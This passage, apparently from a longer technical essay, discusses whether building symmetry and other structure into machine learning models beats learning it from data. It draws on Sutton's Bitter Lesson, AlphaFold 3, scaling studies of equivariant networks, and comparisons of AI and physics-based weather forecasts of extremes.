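Building structure into a model also takes work. The tutorial *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that large companies may have plenty of computing power but often lack the human time to develop and debug a model. It also quotes a warning that equivariant networks can be difficult to train and need careful tuning.

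### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) concludes more broadly from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers build in human knowledge to get results within a single project, while the available computing power seems fixed. But computation keeps getting cheaper, so far more of it is available soon afterwards.

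In *A Better Lesson*, a reply published a week after Sutton's essay, the roboticist Brooks reads Sutton as claiming that methods with less built-in knowledge have always won. Sutton's word "ultimately" also allows the weaker claim that they win eventually. Someone who needs a counting network this year can accept that a general method may overtake it later. Cheaper computation also cannot help a network choose between two rules that fit its training data equally well.

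AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules that bind to them, does without the built-in symmetry of its predecessor, which represented each amino acid by its own frame of reference. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, replaced the part that used these frames with a network that works directly on the coordinates of atoms and has no rotational equivariance. They had found that simplifying this part of the older system lowered accuracy only modestly, and the frames were awkward for molecules other than proteins. They trained the new network on randomly moved and rotated molecules so that it would learn to handle any position and orientation.

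AlphaFold 3 predicted protein structures more accurately than the earlier system without using built-in rotational symmetry, so the symmetry is not necessary for high accuracy. The comparison does not show that the symmetry was harmful, because many other parts of the system changed too. AlphaFold 3 still breaks some chemical rules. On one benchmark, 4.4% of its predictions had the wrong handedness, even though the ranking procedure penalised this error. Built-in rotational symmetry would not have prevented these errors, because no rotation turns a molecule that has a handedness into its mirror image.

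### Symmetry at larger scales

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, tested the question more directly. They simulated 3 to 10 rigid objects that fall and collide, and trained two transformers to predict each object's next position from its previous two. One transformer was equivariant to shifts, rotations and reflections, and the other was ordinary. Both had other built-in assumptions, such as that objects keep their shape and that the order of the inputs doesn't matter.

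With little training data, the equivariant transformer did much better. Data augmentation, here random shifts, rotations and reflections of the training scenes, closed this gap when the ordinary transformer trained on the same scenes thousands of times. With practically unlimited data, the equivariant transformer still had about half the error for the same amount of computation C, measured in arithmetic operations. The fitted errors were

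1.03/C^0.268 for the ordinary transformer and 0.14/C^0.236 for the equivariant one.

The ratio between the two is about 2.3 at 10¹⁶ operations and 1.8 at 10¹⁹, the ends of the tested range. If the curves continued unchanged beyond that range, they would cross near 10²⁷ operations, above which the ordinary transformer would be better. But the difference between the exponents is within the margin of error, so the experiment does not establish that the curves ever cross. The number of operations is also an imperfect guide to training time, which could differ tenfold between models with the same number. The equivariant transformer used the hardware less efficiently.

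Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage of built-in geometry grows with scale. They trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecular structures to predict energies and the forces on atoms. The error was proportional to C^(−γ), where C is the amount of computation, so error falls faster with computation when γ is larger. The last column shows what each exponent implies for a 1,000-fold increase in computation.

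| Network | Geometric information it uses | γ | Error remaining after 1,000 times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Raw relative positions | 0.142 | 37% |
| EGNN | Equivariant vectors | 0.173 | 30% |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles | 0.255 | 17% |
| eSEN | Higher-order geometric features | 0.403 | 6% |

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that designers should not rely on a network to learn basic symmetries, especially at large scale. They also tested alternatives to building the symmetry in. Adding a penalty for breaking the symmetry did not change the unconstrained network's exponent. When they trained on only 1% of the data for 100 passes, augmentation prevented overfitting, but the exponent was still only about 0.14.

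Their results show that architecture can change how quickly a network improves, but they do not isolate symmetry as the cause. GemNet-OC, which combines information from four atoms at a time, improved faster than EGNN even though it uses simpler geometric quantities. eSEN's exponent rose when the researchers gave it higher-order features, but the simpler versions were also equivariant. Richer geometric features may therefore account for much of the advantage. The two transformers that Brehmer and colleagues compared were more alike, and their exponents did not differ significantly.

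Both studies measured errors on new examples from the same source as the training data, so they show how efficiently networks learn but not how they extrapolate. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) examined the symmetry that image networks learn from data and found that model size, the amount of data or the training method could affect it more than architecture did. But for every kind of network, the learned symmetry was less accurate on test data and out-of-distribution data than on the training data.

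### When more data can replace an assumption

More data improve extrapolation only if they widen the covered range or reveal the relation that continues beyond it. AlphaFold 3's training data are randomly rotated to widen the range. Orientations repeat after a full turn, so these rotations can cover all of them, and a program can compute the correct output for each. The assumption of symmetry is still built in, through the training data instead of the architecture.

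An engineer can combine two photographs of up to 50 objects each into a training picture of up to 100, or ten into a picture of up to 500. This may be enough if no real photograph will ever show more than 500 objects and the combined pictures resemble real crowds. If there is no such limit, the counter needs a rule that works for any number, because some counts will always be larger than those in the training pictures.

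In the epidemic model, data can reveal the relation instead. More case numbers from the first weeks still give only the difference β − 1/D, but medical data on how long patients remain infectious determine D, and the early growth rate then gives β. A few such measurements can improve the forecast more than any number of early case reports, even though they include no observations from the peak. D'Amour and colleagues point out that the epidemic models used for policy rely on outside data in this way.

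The case for built-in structure is less clear in weather forecasting. Physics-based systems solve equations of atmospheric motion, which apply equally to ordinary and record-breaking weather. AI systems learn from a few decades of past weather, which could make them worse at forecasting records. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) reports that Zhang and colleagues found in 2026 that AI systems did worse on record heat, cold and wind, while other studies found them as good as physics-based systems or slightly better on extremes.

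Most of the newer comparisons favour the AI systems:

- *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) found that AI models had greater potential accuracy on record-breaking events.
- *Beyond the record* (2026) tested AI systems that forecast a range of possible outcomes. They beat leading physics-based systems on most variables and at most lead times, even beyond local records.
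- *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) reports that such systems missed far fewer heat records than the main European physics-based forecast.
- *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) compared three AI models on 178 tropical cyclones. The two in operational use had a larger relative advantage over the European forecast near cyclones than they had worldwide.

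These results show that a model without built-in physics can forecast extremes better than one with the right equations, because a physics-based forecast has other sources of error. They are weaker evidence that the AI models extrapolate. A temperature that breaks the record in one town may be normal in a hotter one, so a network trained on global weather may have seen similar conditions elsewhere. The study of heat records explicitly does not rule out limits on extrapolation. A stricter test would hold out every event above a certain intensity, wherever it occurred, and measure how errors grow above that threshold.
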